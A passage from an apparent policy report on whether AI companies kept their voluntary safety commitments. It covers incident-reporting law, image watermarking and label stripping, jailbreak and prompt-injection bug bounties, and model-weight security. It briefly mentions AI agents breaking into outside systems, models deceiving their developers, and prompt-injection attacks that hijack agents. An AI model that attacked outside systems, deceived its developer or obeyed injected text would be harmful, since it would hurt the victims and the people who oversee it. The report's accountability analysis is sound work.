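An AI system's ability to break into another company's computers is surely a dangerous capability under the White House text, so the developer should work toward sharing information about it. The text sets no deadline and doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. The Seoul text would at most call for giving the home government more detail about how the company's safeguards had worked. The Forum's agreement covers models that act autonomously, so OpenAI could share what it learned with the other five members. Hugging Face isn't a member, so the agreement gave it no right to that information.

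The law is more specific about deadlines. The Future of Life Institute summarises three sets of rules:

- California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- New York's RAISE Act will shorten the 15 days to 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule.
- The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

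But the two American laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to involve death or injury from a breach of model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company and hurt nobody would count only if it had also deceived its developer in that way outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A dangerous test result alone doesn't count, so a voluntary notification policy would be useful.

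The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary information sharing separate from legally required reporting. It handles only voluntary sharing and "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to the slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum argues that companies would share less if telling one another about a near miss could trigger a duty to report it. It also warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because nobody has yet found the cause of the incident.

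These points are sensible, and they also suit the Forum's members, who would have fewer duties. Separating sharing between companies from reporting to governments makes sense for near misses, but it is harder to defend for a serious incident, because five competitors could learn what happened before any government did. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's code, would resolve most of the concern about deadlines.

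A company that reports an incident promptly hasn't necessarily done so because of its 2023 or 2024 commitments. It may face a legal deadline, and the victim of an attack can go public at any time, so staying silent might only delay the story and make it worse. Prompt disclosure is still good conduct, but it is much stronger evidence of compliance when nobody outside the company could have found out about the incident.

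Reports on misuse come closer to that standard. The institute lists nine by OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, describing how the company caught state-linked hackers and covert influence campaigns using its models. It also lists three by Anthropic in 2025, the last about a cyber espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI, and one by Google. Many of these cases might never have become public otherwise, and anyone can read the reports, including companies outside the Forum. They are the best public evidence that these three companies share information about threats. However, they also make the companies look good, because most describe a company stopping misuse by outsiders.

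The institute found no comparable reports from xAI or Mistral. In 2025 it noted that Meta regularly reported on influence operations on its social networks but had published nothing similar about its frontier models. In the 2026 version of its framework, Meta promised to update a model's public safety report if the model is involved in a major incident.

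## Outside tests of content labels, flaw reporting and security

Anyone with an account can test a company's promise to label AI-generated images by making one with its product and checking the file for a label. Researchers and journalists who have done this since 2025 found that signatories' image generators usually add a label, but that it often disappears or goes unread once someone posts the image. Outsiders can also read the rules of a bug bounty, though they rarely see the flaws people report through it. They have almost no way to test the security of model weights.

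### How labels work and where they get lost

Most companies use signed provenance data, an invisible watermark or both to label AI-generated content. With signed provenance data, the generator attaches a record to the file stating which tool made it, what edits followed and whether AI was involved. The company signs the record cryptographically and binds it to the file, so software can detect later tampering. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the record is separate from the image and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. A missing record is therefore not evidence of where an image came from.

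An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that detection software can find. The pattern is part of the content itself, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. OpenAI warns, however, that compression, cropping, noise and format conversion can degrade it. Google marks all its AI-generated images this way, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on the company's watermark. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, found that Google's detector failed on a photo of a screen showing one of those images.

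*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, a standard for signed records of a file's origin. It concludes that the specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals and advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The White House promise is less demanding than those security goals, but it does call for "robust" mechanisms, and it is hard to call a record robust if an ordinary upload deletes it.

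### What signatories' generators embed

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They found the systems through Google, Apple's app store and Hugging Face, and made at least two images with each. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student"), and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two kinds of invisible watermark they had detectors for.

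Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) marked their images in a machine-readable way, but those 19 included all seven from companies that made the White House or Seoul commitments.

| Company | Product | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly | Content Credentials | Yes |
| Google | Gemini | Invisible watermark and metadata | No |
| Microsoft | Bing Image Creator | Content Credentials | No |
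| Mistral | Le Chat | Content Credentials | No |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Content Credentials | No |
| Stability | DreamStudio | Invisible watermark | No |
| xAI | Grok | Metadata | No |

Only 12 of the other 43 systems marked their images, so the low overall figure mostly reflects apps whose makers never made these promises. A developer's label can also easily disappear when someone else runs the model. Two of the 43 were Stability models running on Hugging Face's website, and the researchers found no mark on the images from either.

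Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a system as marking its output if they could detect a mark or if the provider's documentation described one, so some of these results may still rely on the company's own claims. They did not test Amazon or Meta. Visible labels were much rarer. Nine systems added one, and five of those let users remove it. The White House text allows marks that only software can read, so the lack of visible labels isn't a breach by the signatories.

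OpenAI's video tool, Sora, had larger gaps. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) confirmed that a clip made with Sora had Content Credentials, but a version of Sora for software developers added neither the credentials nor the visible logo. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that right-clicking a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without credentials. OpenAI also said it put an invisible marker in Sora videos, which may have covered both cases, but at the time only OpenAI could use the detector. The company had promised a tool for checking whether content came from its systems, and a tool that outsiders can't use meets that promise in name only, at best.

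Similarly, Meta claimed in 2023 to be adding an invisible watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that the company had not shared a way to detect it. In July 2026 Meta previewed a public detector for a watermark called Content Seal, which it puts in every picture from its new Muse Image generator. Reuters tried the detector on 40 of those pictures, as reported in NDTV's *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own*. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

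Meta had advertised that the tool worked on cropped images. It replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so this weakness matters, but a mark that survives in nearly half of such cases is still more durable than metadata.

### Public detectors arrive in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to its images, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. It also opened a public page for checking images and audio, but not video. Google had made its own detector widely available over the preceding months.

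Other companies were slower. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* described the publication's census of thirteen providers, conducted with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the six existing detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

Seven of the thirteen providers are signatories: Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The EBU lists public detectors from Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. If the census counted all four, at most two of the other nine providers had a public detector, so at least two of Adobe, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI lacked one. Anyone can inspect Adobe's and Microsoft's Content Credentials on C2PA's public verification page. That arguably keeps the two companies' 2023 promise, but only for files that still have their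 credentials.

New Californian and EU rules on detecting AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. The detectors companies launched that summer are therefore weak evidence that they were keeping a voluntary promise, especially one made three years earlier.

### What social networks display

The White House promise covers what a company's generators embed in content, but not whether a social network then shows a label, even when the same company owns the generator and the network.

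In 2025, Indicator, which investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. That October, The Washington Post tested eight platforms with one Sora clip. All eight removed the clip's Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

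In March 2026, Indicator's second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested labelling on more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Much of this failure comes from incompatible formats. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by IPTC, the press standards body whose tag Meta uses, explains that OpenAI and Google put their labels in C2PA records, while Meta puts its label in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA records but not Meta's tag, so it recognised all the labels from Google and OpenAI and none from Meta. Instagram seems to read Meta's tag but not C2PA records. Pinterest reads both formats but could not interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google uses.

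David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI labelling law, told Indicator the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a fair criticism of the platforms' promises to display labels, but too harsh for the White House commitment, because in most of these cases the generator had added a label and the platform ignored it. Meta's choice of an unsigned tag over the Content Credentials standard was unhelpful, but the White House text doesn't specify one.

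These tests also show why companies scored well on labels despite the failures. Wang and colleagues gave the companies that made images or audio an average of 83.9%, based on the systems those companies had announced. The tests of image generators broadly support that score, since the labels exist and software can usually read them in a newly generated file. Most of the failures occur later, when cropping or uploading removes the label or no one downstream reads it, and the scorers did not test for either problem. Google has the best claim to substantive compliance, because its images had both a watermark and metadata in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with strong watermark protection.

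### Bounties for bad model behaviour

In 2024, OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI has since widened its programme with the *Safety Bug Bounty*, which began in March 2026 and accepts reports of attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time.

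OpenAI also pays for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that defeat its whole set of biology safeguards. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made a temporary programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get its models to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks too, according to the Future of Life Institute.

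These programmes are narrow. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised OpenAI's earlier biology bounty because it covered one model in one application for about three months. Researchers had to apply, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The permanent version removes the time limit but is still private. Secrecy about biological weapons may be justified, but it prevents the public from learning how many jailbreaks the testers found or whether OpenAI fixed them.

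Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta substantively comply with commitment 4, which doesn't list the unsafe behaviours that a bounty has to cover.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a model outside a bounty's rules risk losing their account or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith safety research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. They found that Meta and Anthropic had reserved the "sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher who followed every rule could still depend on the goodwill of the company whose product they had found flaws in.

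A few months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who exposed flaws. Some evidence that the White House signatories broke their promises may therefore never have surfaced.

By 2026 companies could address this by adopting a standard safe harbour for AI research from HackerOne, a firm that runs bounties for other companies. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers attempts to bypass safeguards or provoke unintended outputs, which the firm's older protections for software testing were not designed to cover. Adoption is voluntary, and one company's permission can't bind prosecutors or other firms. Neither set of commitments requires any such protection, so a signatory that offers none has not broken them.

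### What is known about model weights

Outsiders cannot lawfully test a company's defences by trying to steal its model weights. They have to rely on what the company publishes, what auditors certify and which security failures become public.

Anthropic has described its defences in more detail than most companies. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It designed these mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the standard. That exclusion is awkward because the companies specifically promised a programme against insider threats in commitment 3.

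In 2024, the research institute RAND published a scale of five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google uses the scale in its framework to recommend how well developers should protect models with certain dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't show how secure Google's current systems are. No signatory appears to have published an independent rating of its security on this scale.

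Several signatories have general security certificates, such as ISO 27001. An outside auditor checks these, but the company largely chooses which systems the audit covers, and the standard has no specific test for model weights.

The best-known leaks happened before the companies involved had made their promises, or did not involve weights:

- In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online soon after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers.
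- In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. The public learned of this in July 2024, from The New York Times.
- In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of a Mistral model. Mistral made the Seoul commitments four months later.

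These cases show that weights can leak through a trusted researcher or a customer, without anyone breaking into a data centre, but none shows that a signatory broke its promise. The 2026 incidents in which companies' own agents attacked outside systems raise doubts about containment, which is a different problem from theft.

The lack of a known theft since then is weak evidence of good security. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep a theft secret, and the company might too, since neither set of commitments requires it to announce one. For example, the press did not report the OpenAI intrusion for more than a year.

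Some invented numbers show how little a clean record proves. Suppose that a badly protected company has a 30% chance of losing its weights over a few years, and that the public hears about one theft in three. There is then a 90% chance that the public hears of no theft from that company, compared with 100% for a company with perfect security. Someone who started out thinking that a company was equally likely to be either kind should, after hearing of no theft, raise the probability of perfect security only from 50% to:

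1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%
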